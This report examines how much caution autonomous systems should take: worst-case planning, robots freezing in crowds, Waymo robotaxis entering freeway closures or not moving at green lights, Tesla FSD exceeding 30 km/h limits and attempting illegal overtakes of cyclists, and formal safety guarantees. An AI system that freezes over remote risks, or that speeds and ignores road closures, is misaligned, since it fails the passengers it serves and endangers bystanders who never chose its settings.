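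A rough class of risk attitude is often precise enough. With a 5% chance of a jam, a passenger who judges the two routes by the worst 10% of trips and one who judges them by the worst 30% both prefer the slow route, so the car doesn't need to tell them apart. Finer measurement matters when two plans are nearly equal for a passenger, and then the wrong choice is only slightly worse for her. This is a strong reason to prefer a class that people report consistently over a parameter that changes with the test used to measure it.

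A full model of a person's attitude to risk improves most on a class when the odds change, or when the system must distinguish dread of one particular outcome from a general dislike of risk. The model needs varied evidence to do this, and a few well-chosen questions are likely to improve it more than hours of similar driving. A full model is hardest to justify for decisions about rare, severe accidents, where a mistaken model does the most damage. Few people have faced enough of these decisions to reveal their attitude, and what they say about imaginary ones is a poor guide. Fixed limits are a safer basis for these decisions than either a model or a class.

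For everything else, a sensible system would ask the user one question about the area in which it works, offer two or three informative choices, and treat the result as a starting estimate. It should then keep checking whether the user likes what it does. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that some people may be most satisfied with a risk profile that differs from their own attitude to risk, and many drivers prefer a car more careful than they are.

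## How much usefulness caution costs

A car can be so careful that it is barely useful. Critics make this objection to hedging, fixed limits and cautious defaults, including when language models refuse to choose. The objection is clearest for worst-case planning.

Suppose a system can always do nothing, and that this is worth 0 whatever happens. A maximin planner will then take an action a only if

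$$\min_{\omega\in\Omega} V(a,\omega)>0$$

where Ω is the set of possibilities it prepares for and V(a, ω) is the value of the action under possibility ω. Adding a possibility to Ω can lower this minimum but never raise it. Once the set contains, for every action, at least one possibility in which that action does harm, the planner does nothing. A designer who keeps adding possibilities to be on the safe side will probably reach that point, since almost any action could go wrong somehow. This is why the car that Majumdar and Pavone describe never leaves the garage.

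The argument assumes that a possibility counts in full however unlikely it is, and that doing nothing is harmless. Both assumptions can be wrong.

### The price of robustness

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), let the designer choose how many things may go wrong at once. Their planner has a limit b on a total such as time or money. Each unit of activity i uses a_i of it, or up to d_i more if something goes wrong. The planner prepares for any Γ of the activities to go wrong together:

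$$\sum_i a_i x_i+\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{i\in S} d_i x_i\ \le\ b$$

Here x_i is the amount of activity i, which cannot be negative, and S is the group of activities that go wrong. Γ ranges from 0, which gives no protection, to the number of activities, which gives full protection. Bertsimas and Sim showed that adding this kind of protection to a linear program keeps it linear, so it remains easy to solve.

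For example, a robot has 120 minutes for deliveries that take 4 minutes each, or 6 if the customer is slow to open the door. Each customer has an independent 10% chance of being slow.

| Slow customers the plan allows for | Deliveries planned | Chance of running late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 96% |
| Any six | 27 | 1.5% |
| All of them | 20 | 0% |

Giving up three deliveries removes nearly all of the risk, but removing the last 1.5% requires giving up another seven. This tradeoff depends on the delays being independent. If snow slows every delivery, the plan with 27 deliveries takes 162 minutes, and allowing for six slow customers hardly helps.

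### The frozen robot

Robots that move through crowds can freeze in the way the critics describe. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that classify every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause found that prediction errors had little to do with the problem, so better predictions would do little to solve it.

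Suppose two people walk towards a robot with 80 centimetres between them, and the robot needs a metre to pass. If the planner treats their paths as fixed, it will find no way through, even if it predicts those paths perfectly. But each person would move over a little. Trautman argues in his doctoral thesis that a robot that ignores how people make room will always freeze in a dense enough crowd.

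The proposed solution is to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. The model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, and multiplies them together. It then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair at every moment:

$$1-\alpha\,e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The factor is small when two paths come close, so the most probable combination is one in which people and robot make room for each other. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination and then calculates again.

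For *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this by having a robot cross six metres of a university cafeteria among ordinary customers at lunchtime. They completed 488 runs in about three months. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

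| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Expects people to make room | 89 | 28% |
| Also models where people are heading | 108 | 19% |

The first planner had trouble finding safe paths through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough to avoid collisions. Its pessimistic assumptions about people made it less safe as well as less useful. A fourth planner only moved straight ahead and rejected any speed with too high a risk of collision. It had no unsafe runs, but it stopped and waited whenever the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. People steering the robot by remote control did better than every automatic planner.

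The operator walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. The planners that expected cooperation also failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre. Such a planner can be dangerous if someone does not step aside, so it still needs a way to stop.

More recent simulations show how much a safety margin can reduce a system's usefulness. Gonzales and colleagues compared their filter's adaptive margin for prediction errors with a fixed margin and with no margin.

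| Test | Margin | Collisions | Reached goal in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, head-on | None | 16% | 100% |
| | Fixed | 0% | 14% |
| | Adaptive | 2% | 78% |
| Crowd | None | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| | Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| | Adaptive | 3.0% | 84.8% |

In the head-on test, removing the last 2% of collisions meant failing to arrive in time in another 64% of runs. In the crowd, the adaptive margin did better than the other on both measures, so there was no such trade-off between them. The simulated crowd came from a model trained on recordings with no robot present, so real people might react differently to a robot.

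### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have made both kinds of mistake on public roads. Most of the recent reports concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026. The next day, another Waymo encountered a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, where police cars hold back all traffic while a crew clears the road. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the car edged towards a gap, hesitated, and returned to its lane after officers closed the gap.

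California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones, while Waymo stressed that the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also paused freeway rides elsewhere, which had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 20 it issued a recall, a software update, over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

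The problem had occurred before. A passenger told ABC7 Los Angeles that in May his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). The November pause was the second in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A more risk-averse planner might not have prevented these cases, even though they look like too little caution. If the software does not identify a row of cones as a closure, it will detect no risk to avoid. Hogan points out that human drivers who have never encountered a traffic break still slow down and stay behind the police car.

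Excessive waiting is harder to document. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who sat behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes before calling the police. A driver in her position cannot tell whether the cars are uncertain, broken or waiting for instructions. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the 2026 holiday. The cause seems to have been gridlock rather than a cautious planner, but the incident shows how stationary cars can disrupt a city.

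Such reports show that both errors happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate from the three cars on Route 101 would require knowing how many other Waymos met a closure and handled it correctly. News reports are also a poor sample, because they are unlikely to mention a car that waits ten seconds too long at every junction.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Crash rates are easier to compare. Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 instead of 1,025.

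The method is to divide crashes, regardless of fault, by miles driven and compare the rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. According to Waymo, the benchmarks are for surface streets, so the comparison does not cover freeways, where California found the hazard. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed, but that analysts have criticised the data for covering only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

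The number of serious crashes is small. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer such crashes up to March 2026. If that is 94% of the human total, human drivers would have had about 48 and Waymo had about three. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even if the human benchmark is exact, the true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, which is still a large improvement.

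However, the comparison does not show how much usefulness Waymo's cars lose by being cautious. They may be safer because they brake early and keep their distance, or because they have sensors on every side and no driver who could be tired or drunk. In the second case, Waymo could make them more assertive without losing much safety. Crash rates also leave out the time that passengers and other drivers lose when a car hesitates.

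### Ways to reduce the cost

A planner can avoid freezing by preparing for fewer possibilities and using better information to choose them. The delivery plan that allows for six slow customers and the robot that expects people to make room both do this. However, the planner may leave out a possibility that matters. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars keep meeting situations they have no scripted response to. A planner can also keep the unlikely possibilities but give them less influence, for example by weighing the average against CVaR.

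Minimising the maximum regret (minimax regret) instead of maximising the worst-case value (maximin) takes account of what the system loses by doing nothing, which prevents it from freezing over small harms, though not over remote catastrophes. Suppose crossing a room is worth 20 to a robot's owner under most possibilities and −2 under one, while staying put is always worth 0. Under maximin, the robot stays put. Under minimax regret, it crosses, because staying has a maximum regret of 20 and crossing has a maximum regret of only 2. If crossing were worth −1,000 under the bad possibility, the robot would stay put under minimax regret too, even if the odds of that possibility were one in a million.

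A designer can also reserve the strictest caution for irreversible harm. Suppose a software agent's task has 100 steps, of which five are irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. If each approval takes 20 seconds, approving every step takes the user 33 minutes, while approving only those five takes less than two. The agent has to know which steps are irreversible, and that can depend on the user. Arriving ten minutes late is usually a nuisance, but it may be irreversible for someone with a flight to catch.

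Stopping can itself be dangerous. Suppose an autonomous car detects something unusual on a freeway. If it stops in its lane, another vehicle hits it one time in 1,000, and if it drives on slowly, it crashes one time in 2,000. Assuming the crashes are equally bad, driving on is the more cautious choice. A worst-case planner that included the danger of stopping would no longer favour stopping, but it could not choose between the two options without the odds, because both can end in a crash. A car also needs a safer fallback than stopping in its lane, such as pulling onto the shoulder.

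### Measuring the trade-off

To measure how much usefulness one system loses through caution, its designers would have to vary only its level of caution. Gonzales and colleagues did this on a small scale by running one filter with different margins. A taxi company could replay thousands of recorded situations in simulation at several settings, then randomly assign the settings that passed to cars on real roads. For each setting, it would record crashes, near misses, and the minutes lost by passengers and other road users.

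An evaluation of self-driving cars should count how often the cars met each kind of hazard. The proportion of construction closures that cars entered shows how often they were too incautious or failed to recognise the closure, and the proportion of clear roads on which they stopped shows how often they were too cautious. Miles driven are a poor denominator for either rate, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure.

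Serious crashes are too rare to show whether a bolder setting is more dangerous. Alvarez reports that Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they take about a year to drive 220 million miles. At a rate of three serious crashes per 220 million miles, half the fleet would have one or two a year. If a bolder setting doubled the rate, the other half would have about three, and nobody could distinguish that difference from chance. The company would have to rely on near misses and minor crashes, and check that settings with fewer of those also have fewer serious crashes.

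## Whose tolerance counts when others bear the risk

A passenger who picks a bolder setting gets all the time it saves but passes some of the added danger to bystanders outside the car, who didn't choose the setting. The first view's case for copying a user's attitude to risk is strongest when only the user bears the consequences, which is rarely true on a road.

### Three answers

One answer is that the user should decide how much risk to accept. Drivers already choose how fast to go and when to overtake, within the law, and can be held liable for harm they cause. But liability gives them only a weak reason to consider others. Compensation cannot undo a serious injury, and a small extra risk spread over thousands of pedestrians usually leads to no crash and therefore no claim.

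Another answer starts from the principle that nobody should endanger strangers without their consent. A workable version gives each bystander a right not to face more than a set level of risk. Taken literally, the principle would give every bystander a veto and stop all traffic, since every trip carries some risk and somebody would always refuse.

The remaining answer is to divide the risk according to a fair rule that counts everyone on the road. The third view's rules for combining users' preferences are similar, but they count only the people the system serves.

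Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist. It can pass close, pass wide by moving into the oncoming lane, or stay behind. The table gives each person's risk in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Pass wide | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Stay behind | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A passenger who considers only her own safety would choose to pass the cyclist closely, which is also the quickest plan. A risk limit of 7 for any bystander rules out that plan but still lets her pass wide or stay behind. If staying behind would take too long, minimising total risk also means passing close, although the cyclist then bears nine-tenths of that risk. If the rule also counts the gap between the two people's risks, the best plan is to pass wide.

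### What people say they want

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked 1,928 Americans in six online surveys about self-driving cars that can save pedestrians only by killing their passengers. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 participants, only 23% approved of a sacrifice that saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

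People were less keen to own a car that minimises deaths. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that participants in the third survey still slightly preferred such a car when they imagined riding alone, but with other people in the car, they preferred one that protects its occupants. Participants also disapproved of laws that would force cars to minimise deaths. In the last survey, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car from 0 to 100. The median was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

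This is a social dilemma because choices that make sense for each buyer can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by 1 unit and raises the risk to everyone else by 3 units in total. Each buyer gains by choosing one, but if everybody does, the average risk rises by 2 units. A law could prevent this, but Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could also lead to more deaths if it discouraged people from buying cars that are safer than human drivers.

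The preference for saving more people also appears when participants have to act. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove in virtual reality and had to choose which of two groups of figures to hit. They generally spared the larger group. But their choices put no one at risk, so the study does not show what cars people would buy for their own families.

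Dilemma questions are also a poor guide to ordinary driving. They offer two options with certain outcomes, while a real planner chooses among many paths and has only probabilities for their outcomes. Someone who would refuse to die for ten strangers might accept an extra risk of one in a billion to spare a cyclist a risk ten times as large, but the surveys did not cover such trade-offs. A European Commission expert group treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management.

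### A planner that divides the risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn the fair-rule answer into software. Their planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. Generate many possible paths and estimate the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. Sort the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no better option.
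3. Score the paths in the best available class on risk, travel time and comfort. If none is fully valid, score them on risk alone.
4. Follow the path with the lowest score for one time step, then plan again.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, and each person's risk on a path is the highest value of this product at any moment. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where others will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from US crash data. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

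$$\Delta v_A=s\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of road users A and B, and s is their relative speed just before the collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding the same way at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The model also treats cyclists and pedestrians as unprotected, but it does not account for age, gender or other personal characteristics.

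The risk part of the score combines three principles:

$$J=w_B\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i\;+\;w_E\,\operatorname{mean}_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|\;+\;w_M\Big(\max_i H_i\Big)^{\gamma}$$

R_i is the risk to road user i, H_i is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and n is the number of road users. The first term measures total risk and the second measures inequality. The third protects whoever could be hurt worst, however unlikely the collision. A γ above 1 reduces the third term's influence. The full method also gives less weight, but never zero, to the risk to people who create danger by breaking traffic rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in the fourth view, relies on a similar idea of blame.

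Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which does not account for risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks recorded for each group of road users. For those outside the car, especially cyclists and pedestrians, these risks were significantly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one. The car's own risk was similar with both. Cyclists and pedestrians still faced more risk than the car did, because a collision hurts them more.

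The accidents were weaker evidence for the ethical planner, since it and the selfish planner caused similar total harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this weaker result to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The tests also left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

The equality term is flawed because it can make the planner reject a path that is safer for one person and no more dangerous for the other. Suppose the car in the table above could pass wide in a way that cuts the passenger's risk from 5 to 3 and leaves the cyclist's at 6. The average would fall from 5.5 to 4.5, but the gap would grow from 1 to 3. With equal weights on these two terms, the score would worsen from 6.5 to 7.5, so the planner would choose the original path. Replacing the gap with the highest individual risk would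 avoid this. The new path would then score 10.5 and the original 11.5, and passing close would still be worst, at 14.

The estimates may also miss how the situation looks to others. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents a planner that can minimise risk as assessed from any road user's perspective, and finds that the risk assessed from other people's perspectives generally differs from the car's own assessment. The car drove more conservatively when others could not easily predict what it would do.

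Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for road users to agree on, but they also suggest that countries or even individuals might choose different values. If each passenger could set the weight on a cyclist's safety, the passenger's choice would still govern the cyclist's risk.

### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla already offers a choice of this kind. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. US owners can choose from five profiles, which the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes as follows.

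| Profile | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lane more often |

The descriptions give no figures for speed. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed, the car may not drive at exactly the speed limit, and the driver is always responsible for the car's speed.

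The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, takes the same view of responsibility. Claims Journal (2025) reports that in October 2025 the agency asked Tesla for information about Mad Max and said the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. That month NHTSA also opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

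Instead of these profiles, the European version has Speed Offset, which lets the driver set a margin relative to the speed limit, and Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts to the flow of traffic (Claims Journal, 2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half. RDW says that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, and that the US and European versions are not comparable. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum margin above the limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 30 km/h zone, that lowers the top speed from 45 km/h to 33 km/h.

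#### Tesla's evidence

Tesla argues that a car should sometimes exceed the limit it has detected, because the detected limit may be wrong and driving much slower than the surrounding traffic is risky. In *Article 39*, its evidence for EU approval, Tesla analysed 708 moments when its European test cars were above the detected limit. After it excluded slow traffic, 680 cases remained, and the car was faster than the median nearby vehicle in only 12 of them.

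All these cases had another vehicle nearby, so the study cannot show how the car behaves on an empty street. It also compares the car with other drivers, who may be speeding too, rather than with what is safe for a pedestrian.

Tesla also reports that North American drivers using FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than those driving Teslas manually with active safety features. Tesla concedes that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that drivers choose when to switch the system on. Its European test cars drove about a million miles without a collision caused by FSD. But at the rates Tesla reports for European owners, manual drivers covering the same distance on the same mix of roads would have had about 0.8 minor collisions on average, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that FSD is safer.

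These figures may also leave out some harm to bystanders. Tesla's examples of collisions are airbag deployments and impacts that nearly trigger them. Hitting the cyclist in the earlier example would change the car's speed by less than 2 km/h, which may be too little to register.

#### The Belgian tests

*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), published on September 24 by the Belgian road-safety group johanna.be, examines speeding and overtaking of cyclists by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Press reports covered the study in November 2026, including Woodard (2026), *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*. The group's testers drove about 400 kilometres over three days in July. In Brussels, the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested, averaging 44 km/h on those stretches, and went faster still when traffic flowed freely.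 It also exceeded the limit in 42% of the cases examined in 20 km/h residential zones.

The car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to do so. Landymore (2026, *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*) adds that the supervising driver had to abort several attempts. The headline is harsher than the study, which found that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

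This was a small test by an advocacy group, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. But it covered the low-speed streets where bystanders are most exposed. Driving a kilometre at 44 km/h instead of 30 saves 38 seconds. johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at the higher speed is nearly six times as likely to die.

The car often recognised a 30 km/h sign but displayed a limit of 50. If the new 10% margin applies to the displayed limit, the car could still drive at 55 km/h on such a street. The error also weakens the driver's supervision, because a driver who trusts the screen has no reason to slow down.

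#### The EU decision

The Flemish transport ministry responded to the study by saying that the driver "remains 100% responsible", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Just Auto reports that Denmark and Estonia gave similar reasons for approving the system. Holding the driver responsible settles who is to blame after a crash, but it does not make the street safer for cyclists.

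The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, wants the EU to reject both speed functions. *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) sets out its legal objection. ETSC had earlier complained in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an unelected committee would decide behind closed doors.

That committee represents the member states, and approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A vote may take place on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on December 1. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported on December 2 that the European Commission had confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before approval. Two days later, Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization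 of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that France would vote in favour. A Swedish transport official said in June that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function.

The argument for matching the speed of traffic is reasonable on a motorway, where a slow car can be a hazard and there are no cyclists. It is much weaker on a 30 km/h street, where the limit exists largely to protect people on foot. A regulator could let drivers choose a margin above the speed limit on motorways and forbid it on 30 km/h streets.

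### Software agents and third parties

A software agent's mistakes can also harm people who never chose its settings, such as customers whose data it leaks or colleagues whose shared files it deletes. Suppose an agent can email 10,000 customers at once, which saves its user $100 of work but has a 1% chance of revealing the customers' addresses to one another. That would cost each customer $5, or $50,000 in total, so the expected harm is $500. If the user would have to pay only $1,000 of the loss, her own expected cost is $10, and even a fairly cautious user may tell the agent to go ahead.

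The same division of authority makes sense here. The user's tolerance can govern risks to her own money and files, while fixed limits cap the risks to others. But an agent often cannot tell whom its actions will affect, so it could not estimate a probability and a harm for each person the way Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does. Limits on kinds of action are more practical. For example, an agent could have to pass a separate check before it publishes something, contacts strangers or changes shared data, whatever its user's settings.

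Making the user responsible protects third parties even less than it does on the road, since most users in Anthropic's test approved a clearly dangerous command. Third parties also have no published rule to cite that is comparable to a speed limit. They often get nothing in return for the risk, whereas most pedestrians benefit from traffic in some way. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build these limits into the agent and prevent users from switching them off.

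## What a proof of safety covers

A developer that builds fixed limits into a car or an agent may have to convince a regulator that the product stays within them. The strongest evidence is a guarantee, which is a mathematical statement that a system meets a specific condition under stated assumptions. But "provably safe" can mean that a system never fails within its model, or only that it fails at most once in twenty attempts. The assumptions may also be false on a real street.

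### Four kinds of guarantee

| What the guarantee covers | Formula | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every modelled case | h(x_t) ≥ 0 for all times t and all w in W | Nothing happens outside W |
| Probability of failure | P(failure) ≤ δ | The odds, or the past cases behind them, match the future |
| Regret | P(regret ≤ B) ≥ 1 − q | The system's beliefs about the person are sound |
| Training | P(g(A(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ | The training data resemble the conditions of use |

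A guarantee for every modelled case means that the safety margin h stays at or above zero for every behaviour of the environment in a set W. The proofs for safety filters, shields and RSS have this form. For RSS, W contains every way the car in front can brake, up to a maximum rate.

A small error in the model can invalidate such a guarantee. For example, Chen, Boggess and colleagues limit their rescue robot's expected distance to 8.89 blocks, based on the range of preferences its user might have. In their model the robot succeeds in moving on 90% of attempts, so a route of eight blocks takes an average of 8/0.9 = 8.89 attempts. If rubble cut the success rate to 80%, the same route would average 10 attempts and exceed the limit, even if the range of preferences was correct.

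A bound on the probability of failure allows some failures but limits how often they happen. KnowNo, the robot that asks for help, has this kind of guarantee.

A bound on regret means that a plan's regret is at most B with a probability of at least 1 − q. If the car in the second view assigns a 90% probability to its passenger being hurried, the fast plan has no regret with 90% probability. For a 95% guarantee, B has to rise to 8, the fast plan's regret if the passenger is cautious.

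A guarantee about training concerns the algorithm A, which turns data D into a policy. The function g measures a policy's harm relative to a limit, and the policy is acceptable if g is zero or less. The guarantee is that A returns an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ.

### Regret when the reward function is unknown

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a bound on regret from a few demonstrations. They draw many reward functions from the posterior, work out the policy's regret under each, and sort the results. With 1,000 draws, the 950th smallest regret is a natural estimate of the level that regret exceeds 5% of the time. Another 1,000 draws would give a slightly different figure, so they move further up the list, to position

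$$k=\left\lceil 950+1.645\sqrt{1000\times 0.95\times 0.05}-\tfrac12\right\rceil=961$$

The 961st smallest regret is high enough with 95% confidence. Brown and Niekum fix the scale of the rewards by making the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

In 200 random navigation tasks, the bound was at least as high as the true regret about 98% of the time. It exceeded the true regret by 0.94 on average after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An older bound, which holds for any reward function, would require 23,146 demonstrations to match that 0.94 average.

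Brown and Niekum also used the method to compare three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on regret | Bound using the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road and ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

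The only safe policy kept to the right, and the worst-case bound ranked it last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so this policy differed from the demonstration mainly in its choice of lane. A collision takes up much less time than driving in a lane, so even the policy that aimed at other cars looked closer to the demonstration. The posterior gave a low probability to reward functions that depend only on lanes, because the demonstrator had also avoided every car.

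The bound depends on an accurate model of the person. When demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time but the method treated them as nearly perfect, the bound was often lower than the true regret. Assuming they were less reliable fixed this, but Brown and Niekum had to choose the assumed level of reliability by hand. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to request the demonstrations expected to lower it most.

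### Seldonian algorithms

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas et al., 2019) uses the term Seldonian for algorithms with a guarantee about training. A typical one splits its data in two, uses one part to find a promising policy, and tests that policy on the other. It returns the policy only if the test shows with enough confidence that the harm is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

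Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate and δ is also 5%. If a fraction f of n independent tests fail, a standard upper bound on the true failure rate is

$$f+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 10 failures in 1,000 tests, the bound is 4.9%, so the algorithm returns the policy. With 5 failures in 500 tests, the observed failure rate is still 1%, but the bound is 6.5%, so the algorithm returns nothing.

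The guarantee counts a refusal to return a policy as safe, so it can hold even when every policy the algorithm returns is unsafe. Suppose a company trains 100 policies for a task so hard that every candidate is unsafe, and the test rejects 95 of them. The algorithm has met a 5% limit on returning unsafe policies, but all five policies that the company can deploy are unsafe. A buyer should therefore ask how often the algorithm refused.

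### Conformal risk control

Basic conformal prediction limits how often a system makes an error. Conformal risk control limits the average size of a loss, which lets a designer treat large errors as worse than small ones. Gonzales and colleagues use it to set the safety margin of a robot among pedestrians.

Whether the robot's next action is safe depends on what people do, which the robot has to predict. Let b be the amount by which an action satisfies the barrier condition given what people actually do, and b̂ the amount given the prediction. The action is safe if b ≥ 0, but the robot knows only b̂. Gonzales and colleagues simulate many encounters, record the error |b − b̂| at each step, and look for the smallest margin λ that satisfies

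$$\text{average of }\max\big(0,\ |b-\hat b|-\lambda\big)\ \le\ a$$

The average gives more weight to later steps and includes a correction for the limited number of cases. The calibration thus controls how far errors exceed the margin on average. To get a probability, Gonzales and colleagues use Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 0.01 can exceed 1 at most 1% of the time. In general,

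$$P\left(|b-\hat b|>\lambda+\frac{a+\beta}{\delta}\right)\le\delta$$

where β allows for differences between the calibration cases and the present one. If the robot is safe now and takes only actions for which b̂ is at least λ + (a + β)/δ, it will be safe at the next step with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee did not fully cover the robot in the tests. Gonzales and colleagues set a to 0.01 and aimed for 99% safety, which requires δ = 0.01 and an extra margin of at least 1. Their algorithm for running the robot subtracts only λ, which it gets from a small neural network that estimates the calibrated margin from the current situation. The proof does not cover the network's errors. Gonzales and colleagues say β is difficult to compute and expect it to be small.

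The adaptive margin still made the robot much safer. It reduced collisions and cut the share of runs in which the robot broke the safety constraint from 57% to 15% in the head-on test and from 81% to 53% in the crowd. Gonzales and colleagues say that the robot did not quite meet its 99% target and blame the network. The head-on figure alone does not show that the robot missed the target, because each run has 80 steps, and a robot with an independent 1% chance of a violation at each step would have at least one in 55% of runs.

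### Failures that an average hides

A correct bound on the probability of failure can still hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its encounters with people. It may fail 1% of the time for nine-tenths of them and 41% of the time for the rest:

$$0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 41\%=5\%$$

The rest might be wheelchair users, whose movements the robot predicts poorly. More calibration data from the same mix of people would confirm the 5% figure without revealing this problem.

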